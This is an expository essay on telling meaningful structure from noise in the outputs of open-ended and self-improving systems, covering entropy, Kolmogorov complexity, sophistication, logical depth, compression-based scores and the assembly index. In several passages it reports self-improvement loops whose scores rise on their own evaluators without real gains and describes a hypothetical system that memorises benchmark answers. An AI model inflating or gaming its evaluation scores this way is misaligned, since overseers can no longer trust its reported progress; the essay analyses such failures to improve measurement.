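# Telling meaningful structure from noise in the outputs of open-ended learning systems

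## What the measures have to tell apart

An open-ended system is a computer system designed to keep producing new and worthwhile outputs with no fixed end point. The idea comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, whose researchers took biological evolution as their model. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes open-ended evolution as the ongoing production of novel, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity, and notes that researchers don't fully agree on a definition. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), some definitions require endless novelty and others require endless complexity. The choice of definition matters because a random-number generator produces endless novelty of a sort.

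Self-improving systems, whose outputs include new versions of themselves, overlap with open-ended ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a system as self-improving when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator (a test suite, a judging model or a person) determines what "better" means. Most of the difficulty lies in the evaluator, because a narrow or noisy one will certify improvements that are not there. Chen and colleagues identify measuring self-improvement, to a standard that governance could rely on, as the most understudied area in the field.

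### Three systems

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial-life world that starts with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an old 8-bit processor. The world has no built-in rule for copying programs. Bytes mutate at random, pairs of programs join end to end, and an emulated processor runs the joined code, which may overwrite either half. A program that happens to copy itself over its partner therefore spreads. Each of 32 regions also has a polynomial for its programs to compute, and programs that get it right on three sampled inputs interact far more often than those that fail. Over a million rounds, both self-copying and arithmetic arose from the random bytes.

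A coding agent that rewrites its own code consists of a language model and the software around it: prompts, tools, memory and control logic. The model stays fixed while the agent edits that software, and the new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a prominent example, uses benchmark scores to help choose which earlier version to modify next.

The clearest example of an agent that runs machine-learning experiments in a loop is *autoresearch*, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026). The agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks the model's loss on validation data, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. It runs about a hundred experiments a night; VentureBeat reported an overnight run of 126.

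In all of these cases, an output is any single thing the system produces and an assessor examines, such as a 32-byte program, a new version of the agent, or an edited training file.

### Three questions

The measures have to distinguish whether one output contains structure, whether the stream of outputs keeps adding structure, and whether the system is becoming more capable. These questions are easy to confuse because in a healthy run the answer to all three is yes. Structure here means the part of an output that follows patterns a model can capture and reuse, and noise means the part that an observer cannot predict better with more data or more examples. Capability growth is a lasting rise in what the system can do on tasks it was not selected on.

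A structured output can stop a system from producing anything new. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment by Walter Fontana, the "Turing gas", in which small functions are paired at random. When f is paired with g, the result f(g) replaces some function in the population, so the population's size stays constant. Often the whole population converged on the identity function, which returns its input and so produces another copy of itself when applied to a copy. The identity function has structure, in that it does one definite thing and thereby reproduces. But once the population contains nothing else, every pairing produces the same function. Fontana had to forbid the identity function in some experiments.

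The outputs in a stream can also lose value gradually. In the logs of AutoSOTA, where agents propose changes to improve a metric, *Rehearse* (2026) found that 70% of proposals helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onward. The average improvement from proposals that helped fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If failed proposals count as zero, the expected gain per proposal fell about twentyfold, from 2.5% to 0.13%, while the log kept growing.

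A system can also become more structured without becoming more able. In the world of Cicala and colleagues, the first self-copiers to spread were long chains of paired instructions that moved two bytes at a time. They needed all 32 bytes of a program to do this, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of polynomials solved fell as they took over, even though the random soup became orderly. The number recovered, and then grew, only when a more compact copier displaced them. An assessor who tracked only the spread of self-copying code would have recorded progress while ability was falling.

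The same team then penalized programs for running time. Programs began to halt as soon as they had the answer, and in a minority of runs they branched on an input value that distinguished the arithmetic test from an ordinary meeting. This structure was new and rather intricate, but solutions emerged at the same overall rate, so capability did not improve unless efficiency is counted as part of it.

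Testing ability directly is the obvious remedy, and it brings troubles of its own. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with 60 programming tasks guiding its selection. Its score on those tasks rose by 26.7 points, but on two other benchmarks it slipped by 0.7 and 1.3. (With a different language model, in a single run, one of the two did improve, by 6 points.)

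Luck can inflate a score, just as fitting to the test can. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined GEPA, a method that improves a language model's instructions by trial and selection, on two text-classification tasks. When versions were selected using only 16 validation items, the winner's validation score implied a gain of 25 points on each task. On held-out data, which neither the system nor its search had used, the gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. On 16 items, the score of a version with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points. The search had 114 candidates on one task and 80 on the other, so luck largely determined which one scored highest. With 256 items, the standard error drops to about 3 points, and the implied gains fell to 3.0 and 3.7 points, while the held-out gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

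### Two measures of information, and why noise wins

Information theory offers two classical quantities that look like candidates for measuring structure. Both come in bits.

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948. For a source X that emits each outcome x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is a lower bound on the average number of bits it takes to transmit an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that always lands heads has 0. To apply the formula to a string of n characters, *Organized Complexity* (2016) assumes that each character has the same fixed probability at every position and multiplies the result by n.

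Kolmogorov complexity dispenses with probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is a universal computer, p a program that makes U print x and halt, and |p| the program's length in bits. A different programming language changes K by at most a constant, which does not depend on x.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish entropy, which is a property of a source, from Kolmogorov complexity, which is a property of an individual object. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a long and intricate book. Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic definition of information suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he had trouble seeing how to apply it to a novel. Still, the average Kolmogorov complexity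 of the strings a source emits equals the source's entropy, up to a constant that depends on how hard the source is to describe.

As an example, we can compare three strings of 1,000 bits. The first is all zeros, and the second records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The third is a short working program, perhaps a sorting routine, written in 125 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. We assume that 42% of the program's bits are ones.

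| String of 1,000 bits | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 bits | tens of bits |
| Working program | about 981 bits | at most about 875 bits, plus a short unpacking routine |
| Fair coin flips | about 1,000 bits | almost certainly about 1,000 bits |

The string of zeros can be described by an instruction to print a zero 1,000 times. The working program's entropy follows from its share of ones. The bound on its Kolmogorov complexity follows from the way text is encoded. Every plain-text character starts with a zero bit, so a shorter description can leave out those 125 bits, and repeated words in the code allow further savings. The coin flips allow no such savings because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of this length has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

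Both measures rank the coin flips highest, although the sorting routine is the only one of the three strings worth keeping. Every later measure is an attempt to solve this problem.

Entropy is also insensitive to patterns beyond the frequency of the symbols, as Dehghani (2025) points out in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*. The string 010101… has as many ones as a typical run of coin flips, so it gets the same 1,000 bits. Kolmogorov complexity reflects the alternation, but it still gives random strings the highest values.

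Reversing the scale would rank the string of zeros first. Rewarding middle values doesn't work either, even though interesting things do seem to lie between order and chaos. A string of 500 zeros followed by 500 coin flips is worthless, yet it scores in the middle, with a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500 bits and an entropy of about 811. Dehghani explains that regularity and randomness are independent properties, and one object can have a lot of both. A single total therefore can't separate them. Two later measures are meant to avoid this problem. Sophistication is the length of only the part of a nearly shortest description that captures the regularities, and logical depth is the running time of a nearly shortest program.

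### The observer

Whether a string is noise depends on what the observer knows and can compute, which the examples so far have left out. A pseudorandom generator, for instance, is a short program that stretches a small random seed, say 256 bits, into a much longer string, say a million bits. Someone who has the generator and the seed can reproduce every bit, but someone without the seed and with a realistic amount of computing time can't guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

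Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) quantify the gap in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. When a secure generator stretches k random bits into n, the Shannon entropy of the output is only k bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about k bits plus the length of the generator. They prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the usual formal stand-in for feasible computation, the output's unpredictable content is between n − 2 − nε and n + c bits. Here c is a constant, and ε is the tiny advantage such an observer may have in telling the output from true randomness. With the seed and string lengths above, the Shannon entropy is 256 bits, while the unpredictable content is nearly a million bits for such an observer working from the string alone. The observer can learn almost no structure from it. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, an unproved conjecture on which much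 of modern cryptography also rests.

If the seed is shortened to 32 bits, whether the string counts as noise or as trivial depends on the observer's compute budget. There are then about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and an observer who can try them all will find the right one. The same string that was noise to an observer with a smaller budget is trivial to this one.

Structure also depends on the observer. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, forming small moving shapes. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the grid cell by cell and doesn't need to learn about the shapes. A limited observer does better to learn the kinds of shapes and how they behave when they meet, and so may extract more structure from the grid than the rule contains.

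Any measurement of structure or noise is incomplete until the assessor names the observer and its computing budget. When the system being assessed is stronger than the observer, a high noise reading may mean either that the output is random or that the observer is too weak to find the pattern.

### The order of work and four test inputs

It makes sense to begin with single outputs, since assessing them requires only the output and an observer. The stream comes next because it requires the history of the run. Ability comes last because it takes the most work to test. The assessor needs tasks on which the system has never been selected, and usually repeated runs.

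At every stage the assessor can try out a measure on inputs for which the right answer is already clear. Four are enough to expose most failures:

- Pure noise: coin flips, or the output of a pseudorandom generator whose seed the observer lacks. A sound measure finds no structure in it, however long it goes on. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both fail here if one reads them as measures of structure.
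- Mere repetition: many copies of one output. The pattern should count once and the copies for next to nothing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues devised a score, entropy per character minus Kolmogorov complexity per character, that correctly gives long random strings about zero. Many copies of one random string score high. That suited their purpose, which was to notice when a self-copier had taken over, but it rules the score out as a measure of continuing growth.
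- Useless variety: a coding agent that renames its variables in every generation, or a generator of programs that differ only in an arbitrary constant. Each output is new and each one runs. A count of distinct outputs climbs forever, and a sound measure of the stream levels off.
- A memorised test: a system that has stored the answers to the benchmark. Its score is perfect and its ability on other tasks is what it was before. Milder forms turn up in practice. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, let an automated loop retrain a language model of 30 billion parameters, and the loop pushed its internal score to 0.93–0.94 while the score on an outside leaderboard stayed at 0.84–0.85.

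## The ideal definitions of structure and why they cannot be computed

In the 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed splitting the description of a string into two parts, one for its patterns and one for the patternless remainder. Several formal definitions of structure build on that split. No assessor can calculate them for a real run, but they specify exactly what a practical measure has to approximate.

### The two-part code

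A two-part code begins with a model, which describes the regularities of a string, and then adds the detail that picks out this string from all the others that fit the model. In the version that Bédard (2020) sets out in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, the model is a finite set S of strings that includes the string x. Apart from a small constant, the length of the code in bits is

K(S) + log₂|S|.

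K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts, and |S| is the number of members. Given this list, log₂|S| bits are enough to specify the position of x in it.

Two models are always available for a string x. The set that contains only x takes about K(x) bits to describe, and no more bits are needed to identify x. The set of all strings of the same length n has a very short description, but specifying the position of x in it takes n bits. For other strings, a good model lies between these two. For 500 zeros followed by 500 coin flips, a good model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings that start with 500 zeros. A short program can list them and the position takes 500 bits, so the total is close to the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The model part is tiny, which correctly reflects how little meaningful structure the string has.

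### Sophistication and effective complexity

In the 1980s Moshe Koppel introduced the name sophistication for the length of the model part. For finite sets the definition is

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest description of a set S that contains x and gives x a two-part code at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x. The number c is called the slack, or significance level. Without this limit on the length of the two-part code, the set of all n-bit strings would be an acceptable model for every n-bit string, and every string would score close to zero.

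We can try three strings of n bits. If x is all zeros, the set containing only x qualifies, and its description is a short loop plus about log₂ n bits to state the length. If x comes from coin flips, the set of all n-bit strings almost certainly qualifies, because no program for x is much shorter than n bits. Describing that set also takes only about log₂ n bits. The third string is the first n binary digits of pi. As *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explains, its Kolmogorov complexity is also about log₂ n bits, since a fixed program can compute the digits given n. Sophistication can't exceed Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, so the sophistication of pi's digits is low too.

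In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) mention a string with high sophistication, a table that records whether each program shorter than n bits ever halts. The table has 2ⁿ − 1 entries but a Kolmogorov complexity of only about n bits, much like n coin flips. Unlike the coin flips, it has very complicated structure.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in 1996. Here a probability distribution P takes the place of the set. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) gave the idea a precise form in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*:

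E(x) = min { K(P) : P(x) ≥ 2^(−(1+δ)H(P)) and K(P) + H(P) ≤ K(x) + Δ }.

P is a candidate theory of how x arose. K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the theory, P(x) is the probability the theory gives to x, and H(P) is the theory's entropy, which measures how random its outcomes are. The first condition requires x to be a typical outcome of the theory, which means that its probability is around 2^(−H(P)), within a tolerance set by δ. The second condition requires K(P) + H(P) to exceed the length of the shortest program for x by at most Δ bits. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(P) among the theories that meet both conditions.

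The uniform distribution over n-bit strings meets these conditions for a string of coin flips, and Ay and colleagues prove that the effective complexity of an incompressible string is at most log₂ n bits plus a smaller term. If x is a string of zeros or the digits of pi, a distribution that gives x a probability of 1 has no entropy and takes about K(x) bits to describe. K(x) is small for both strings, so their effective complexity is also low.

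Gell-Mann and Lloyd also allowed further constraints on the theories, which makes the result depend on the assessor. Ay and colleagues imagine a scientist who wants to explain the present state of the universe and considers it important that the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only theories that predict such a value, and so tends to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who treats the value as an accident. Similarly, an assessor of a coding agent who requires the theory to generate only programs that compile may get a higher value from the same output than one who doesn't. Dropping the constraints removes this subjectivity, but the resulting measure differs from sophistication only by terms of order log n.

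### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth is a running time rather than a length:

depth_c(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The depth of x is the number of steps taken by the fastest program that prints x on the universal computer U and is at most c bits longer than the shortest such program. The definition allows the extra c bits because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may run much faster.

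Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes a deep object as one that contains internal evidence of a long computation or a long evolution. A string of zeros is shallow because a small loop prints it quickly. A string of coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest programs contain the string more or less verbatim and only have to copy it out. The depth of pi is less clear. Timing any short program for it gives an upper limit on its depth, but a lower limit requires a proof that no equally short program is faster. Bennett suggests that the second million digits of pi may be deep, but notes that this is unproven.

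Bennett's "slow growth law", a property of depth that suits open-ended systems particularly well, holds that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Copying an object therefore adds little depth. In Bennett's example, one bacterium is much more complex than none, but a bottle full of its descendants is only slightly more complex than the first bacterium.

However, an output can be deep and still useless. Bennett once remarked that a worthless beer-can pull-tab was probably nearly as deep as the civilization that had produced the beer, because nothing simpler could plausibly account for it. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, also object that short, fast programs such as the Game of Life can produce patterns that many people would consider complex but that need not be deep.

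A pair of outputs can be deep even when each output is shallow on its own. Bennett takes a deep string x and a string r of coin flips, and forms a string y that has a one wherever x and r differ and a zero elsewhere. Both r and y are almost certainly random and shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover x, so the pair is deep. An assessor who scored the two outputs separately would miss this depth.

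### Statistical complexity

The fourth definition applies to a process that emits symbols, and it doesn't involve programs. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* traces it to Peter Grassberger, James Crutchfield and Karl Young. We group the possible histories of the process so that two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The groups are the causal states. The statistical complexity is their entropy:

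C_μ = −Σ P(σ) log₂ P(σ),

where P(σ) is the probability that the process is in causal state σ, the sum runs over all the states, and the μ is only a label. The result is the average amount of memory, in bits, that an optimal predictor has to keep about the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal states predict as well as the entire past does, and that no other set of states does so with less memory.

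A process that emits only zeros has one causal state, because its future is always the same. A fair coin also has one, because no history helps to predict the next toss. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* confirms that a process with a single causal state has a statistical complexity of zero. The alternating sequence 010101… has two causal states, one after a zero and one after a one. Each occurs half the time, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit.

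The digits of pi are a fixed string, not a random process, so the definition doesn't apply to them directly. An assessor could still estimate the states from a long run of digits. Recent digits give no known statistical help in predicting the next one, so the estimate would be a single state and 0 bits, the same as for coin flips.

Other cases are harder to defend. A coin that repeats its last result with a probability of 50.1% has two causal states that differ only slightly, but each occurs half the time, so its statistical complexity is one bit, the same as for perfect alternation. At exactly 50%, it drops to zero. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) describes this kind of result as puzzling. The measure also ignores structure inside the symbols. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that highly organized but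 almost deterministic strings can have a statistical complexity of nearly zero. If a system repeatedly emits the same intricate program and we treat each copy as one symbol, there is only one causal state, so the statistical complexity is zero.

The proofs also assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. An open-ended run that works as intended violates this assumption, because its later outputs differ systematically from its earlier ones.

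Finding the states takes a lot of data as well. *What Is a Macrostate?* reports that some algorithms converge on the correct states under mild assumptions, given enough observations, while *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that no general-purpose way to construct the predictor exists. Even with two symbols, there are over a million possible histories of length 20, and the assessor has to see many of them repeatedly. When every symbol is a new program, the same history may never occur twice.

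### How the definitions compare

| String of n bits | Sophistication | Effective complexity | Logical depth | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about log₂ n bits at most | about log₂ n bits at most | about n steps | 0 bits |
| Coin flips | about log₂ n bits at most | about log₂ n bits at most | about n steps | 0 bits |
| First n binary digits of pi | about log₂ n bits at most | about log₂ n bits at most | no useful lower bound known | 0 bits if estimated from the digits |

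The table omits constants and smaller terms. Coin flips score low in every column, whereas their entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are high. The definitions treat the digits of pi differently. Pi has low sophistication and effective complexity because a short program generates every digit. An estimate of statistical complexity doesn't detect that program and treats the digits as noise. Only logical depth measures the computation needed to produce the digits, and nobody can prove how deep they are.

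The three program-based measures are closer than they look. To compare a running time with a length, Antunes and colleagues use the Busy Beaver function BB(k), the largest number of steps that any program of at most k bits can run before it halts. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Its inverse, bb(t), is the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. Let depth^bb stand for the depth after this conversion into bits. They prove that for some constant e and all sufficiently long strings x of length n,

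depth^bb_{c + e log n}(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log n, and
soph_{c + e log n}(x) ≤ depth^bb_c(x) + e log n.

So sophistication and converted depth agree, up to terms of order log n in both the value and the slack. Antunes and colleagues show that the same holds for effective complexity without constraints.

A depth of 10¹⁵ steps converts to only a few dozen bits, because a program that counts to 10¹⁵ needs at most about 50 bits to state the number, plus a short loop. A string with a sophistication of thousands of bits would need a running time longer than is physically possible.

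Ay and colleagues found the same gap by starting from effective complexity. Their theorem covers strings that meet a mild technical condition, which most random strings also satisfy. If the effective complexity of such a string x exceeds a certain threshold, its depth is greater than f(K(x)), where K(x) is the string's Kolmogorov complexity and f is any increasing function that a short program can compute. For example, f(n) could be a tower of powers n levels high. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down K(x). If K(x) is a million bits, the threshold is about 20 bits, plus smaller terms and constants. Random strings have effective complexity just below the threshold and are shallow. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

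### Why nobody can calculate them

The program-based measures can't be computed for the same reason Kolmogorov complexity can't, which is that no general method can determine whether a program will ever halt. A string that looks random may be the output of a short program that is still running. An assessor can at least keep lowering an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity by finding shorter programs. Aaronson and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for sophistication, because it involves two searches that depend on each other. Finding a better model lowers the estimate, but finding a shorter program for x tightens the limit on the total length, which may disqualify the current model and raise the estimate again.

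Proof doesn't help either. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any sound formal system there is a constant L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L. Suppose it could prove this for arbitrarily large L. A small program could then search through the system's proofs until it found one for a given L, and print the string. That program needs only about log₂ L bits plus a constant, which for large L is far less than L, so the string's complexity would be less than L, contradicting the proof.

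No one can prove that a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity is above a certain constant L. Since high sophistication implies high Kolmogorov complexity, Finzi and colleagues conclude that no one can prove a particular string's sophistication to be above a constant either. They report that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, about as much as a paragraph of plain text. Nearly all long strings have a Kolmogorov complexity above L, and highly sophisticated strings certainly exist, but no one can prove either property for a particular string.

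Bennett's method for constructing provably deep strings is consistent with Chaitin's limit. The method simulates every computation of up to 2ᴺ steps and prints the first N-bit string that such computations are sufficiently unlikely to produce. This string is about 2ᴺ steps deep, but a program of roughly log₂ N bits can also run for 2ᴺ steps, so the string's depth is tiny after the Busy Beaver conversion.

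Sophistication can also depend heavily on the choice of slack. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some constant e and any large c, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the slack rises from c to c + e log c. For a million-bit string of this kind, that small increase would lower the sophistication by at least 750,000 bits. One remedy, coarse sophistication, adds the slack to the sophistication and takes the smallest value of c + soph_c(x) over all c. Even then, according to Antunes and colleagues, a slight change in the weight given to c can alter the result drastically.

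Aaronson and colleagues raise the most damaging objection for open-ended systems. Suppose a short program that uses random numbers produces x, and take as a model the set of all outputs about as probable as x. With unlimited time, one can list this set by working through every possible run, so describing it takes only the program and on the order of log n additional bits. Because x is almost certainly a typical member of the set, its sophistication is almost certainly low.

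The artificial-life world of Cicala and colleagues is a program of this kind. Its population amounts to about 134 million bits, but the population's sophistication almost certainly never exceeds the length of the simulator's code by more than a modest number of bits, which mainly specify the round and the probability. This limit is practically the same before self-copying appears and after arithmetic has evolved. An agent built on a language model has a much higher limit, because the model's weights count as part of the program, but that limit still doesn't rise during the run unless new data come in from outside. Sophistication therefore can't reflect the growth that an open-ended system is supposed to produce. Logical depth can in principle, because a longer history can leave evidence of more computation, but the assessor has no way to measure depth.

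### A specification for practical measures

The ideal definitions still provide requirements for a practical measure. It should report structure and randomness as two numbers, and coin flips should raise only the second. It should count the model's own length in bits, since otherwise a model that simply stored the output would count as explaining it. Copies should add next to nothing, but the original should count, which statistical complexity doesn't guarantee. The assessor should score related outputs both separately and together, in case the structure lies in the relationship between them, as in Bennett's pair of strings.

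Assessors should report any tolerance they used alongside the score, preferably with results for several settings. If changing the tolerance by a few bits reverses the ranking of two outputs, the ranking isn't evidence of a real difference between them. Assessors who decide in advance which regularities matter, such as compiling or passing a test, should also state their choice, because a different one could change the score.

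The last requirement is a limit on computing time. Aaronson and colleagues note that their argument about short programs fails if both the model and the step from the model to the string are limited this way, and that these limited versions are the only ones anyone can hope to compute. File compressors give a rough approximation, and epiplexity gives a more exact one. Epiplexity is the length of the model part of the best two-part code that runs within a fixed computing limit.

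## Measuring outputs with file compressors and other counts

A compressor such as gzip finds repetition in a file and writes a shorter file from which it can rebuild the original. The shorter file's length, plus the fixed length of the unpacking program, is an upper limit on the original's Kolmogorov complexity. On its own this number ranks noise highest, so the usual procedure adds steps meant to take the noise out:

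1. Choose a representation. The assessor writes the output as a string or grid of symbols. A program might become its raw text, or a list of instructions in which standard names replace the programmer's own. This step removes differences that don't matter, such as renamed variables.
2. Blur it to a chosen scale, which physicists call coarse-graining. For a picture, this means averaging neighbouring values and rounding the averages to a few levels. Blurring removes random detail finer than the chosen scale.
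3. Compress the blurred version. This removes repetition, so a pattern that recurs many times counts roughly once.
4. Put a shuffled copy, with the same symbols in random order, through the same steps. The copy's compressed size reflects the file format, the mix of symbols and whatever noise survived the blurring. Any gap between the two sizes comes from the arrangement of the symbols.

Whether a structured picture compresses to a larger or smaller file than its shuffled copy depends on the blur. A strong blur turns the shuffled copy almost uniformly grey, so the structured picture makes the larger file. Without a blur, the structured picture makes the smaller file because shuffling destroys repetition. For pure noise, the two files are nearly the same size with or without the blur.

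Aaronson and colleagues call the compressed size of a blurred object its apparent complexity, and describe it as a severely restricted form of sophistication. In this form, the model is the set of all objects that would look the same after blurring. The assessor determines the model by choosing the blur, so there is no search for the best one.

### Cream and coffee

Aaronson and colleagues tested this on a simulated cup of coffee. They filled the top half of a square grid with ones, for cream, and the bottom half with zeros, for coffee. In the interacting version, each step swaps one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles, so two particles never share a cell. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves one cell in a random direction at every step. The separate layers and the uniform mixture are both easy to describe, but the states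 in between look more complicated. A good measure of complexity should therefore rise and then fall as the cream mixes in.

They replaced every cell with the average of a square of cells around it, sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. They used the compressed size as an estimate of complexity, and the compressed size of the original grid as an estimate of entropy. The entropy estimate grew as the liquids mixed, and the complexity estimate rose and then fell in both versions, as they had hoped.

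In the non-interacting version, though, the peak was an artefact of the rounding. As the cream spreads, it forms a smooth gradient from top to bottom, so some row of the blurred picture lies on the border between two rounding levels. Blurring shrinks the random fluctuations, but those that remain push cells in that row to one side or the other. Rounding then magnifies these small differences into a ragged line, which takes gzip many bits to encode.

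To correct this, Aaronson and colleagues used seven levels instead of three. They also found the most common level in each row and changed any cell one level away to match it. The non-interacting curve flattened to a low value, while the interacting curve still rose and fell, with somewhat more noise.

They also proved that the flat curve is right for large grids. Without interactions, the expected amount of cream at any point depends only on its height and the time. A short program can therefore calculate the level of every row from the grid's width n and the number of steps t, so describing the corrected picture takes only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant. The proof requires blurring squares large enough for chance to average out. With ten levels and a grid 100 cells wide, their formula requires squares much wider than about 55 cells, which is over half the grid's width. For the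 interacting version, they have simulations but no proof. Since a compressor gives only an upper limit, a better description might shrink that peak too.

Several common checks would have missed the false peak. Its height grew in proportion to the grid's width, and a straight line fitted that growth about as well as it did for the interacting peak (r² of 0.973 against 0.980). Switching compressors wouldn't have helped, because the ragged line would still have been there. Comparing the grid with a shuffled copy wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because shuffling the whole grid destroys the gradient that causes it. Shuffling within each row would have worked, since it keeps the gradient and the ragged border. But both this check and the correction depend on knowing that the rows should be uniform, and someone assessing a coding agent rarely knows anything comparable about its output.

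### High-order entropy

The score that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues devised to notice a takeover by self-copiers is called high-order entropy. For a string x of n characters, it is

H(x) − K(x)/n,

where H(x) is the entropy per character and K(x) the Kolmogorov complexity. The first term stands in for the shuffled copy, since it is roughly what a good compressor would need per character for a long one. In practice they replaced K(x) with the compressed size from brotli, a general-purpose compressor.

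Their main experiment used a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a tiny language with ten instructions. In each round the programs met in random pairs, and each pair ran as one joined program, as in the world of Cicala and colleagues. The score jumped within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs, as self-copying programs took over. In one run they attached a tracer to every byte to track its origin. The number of distinct tracers fell sharply just as the score jumped, which is good independent evidence that the jump marked a takeover.

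The score's bias towards copies, mentioned earlier, is severe. A million random bytes have an entropy and a Kolmogorov complexity of about 8 bits per byte, so their score is about 0. If we append an identical copy, the entropy stays at 8 but the complexity per byte halves, and the score rises to 4. Ten copies score about 7.2, and further copies bring the score closer to 8, the maximum for bytes. The string 010101… likewise scores 1 bit per character, the maximum for two symbols. The score can fall if the copies later diversify into many different programs.

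The score also misses the first self-copier. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, tested programs for self-copying directly. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and so on for five generations. If at least 48 of the 64 bytes come out consistently across repeated trials, the program counts as a self-replicator. The first one appeared after about 2.5 million pairings on average. That is fewer than 40 rounds in a soup of 131,072 programs, although the two papers used slightly different versions of the language.

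This changed the interpretation of the original experiment. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had concluded, from when and how often the score jumped, that self-replicators arise mostly through programs modifying themselves and each other. The detector found the first self-replicator after the soup had produced about 5 million programs. Sampling uniformly random bytes took about 29 million programs, but sampling from a hand-tuned mix of bytes took only 94,000. Self-replicators needed interaction to spread, and the compression score had measured that spread.

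### The assembly index

Assembly theory, which Leroy Cronin, Sara Walker and their collaborators developed to detect life without assuming any particular chemistry, counts construction steps instead of bits. The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic units, when any part already built can be reused. Bieniawski (2026), in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, gives 01010101 an index of 3, because we can join 0 and 1, then double the result twice. The string 00011101 has few reusable parts, so its index is 6.

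Long random strings offer little to reuse as well, so the index alone is high for noise. The theory therefore combines it with the copy number, which is how many identical copies of the object exist. Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, give the combined quantity as

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) nᵢ / N,

where aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th type of object, nᵢ its copy number and N the total number of objects. The sum covers only types with more than one copy. In a test that included biological samples, meteorites and simple chemical mixtures, molecules with an index above 15 and more than 10,000 copies came only from living sources.

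A high copy number is informative in chemistry because chance rarely makes the same intricate molecule thousands of times. On a computer, however, a two-line loop can print one random string 10,000 times. That string has a high index and a high copy number, so the combined quantity can detect copying, much as high-order entropy does, but not whether the thing copied is any good. The threshold used for molecules doesn't carry over either, and Siebert and colleagues say that each kind of material needs its own.

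Hector Zenil's research group argues that the index amounts to ordinary compression. According to *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, it performs about as well as other simple coding schemes and worse than indexes that also credit patterns a short program could compute. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2024) goes further and claims to prove that assembly theory is fully equivalent to Shannon entropy. It places the theory's method in the Lempel–Ziv family of compressors, which includes gzip. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes and colleagues, 2025) replies with worked examples in which the index differs from entropy and from the output of standard compressors. It adds that laboratory instruments can probe a molecule's index.

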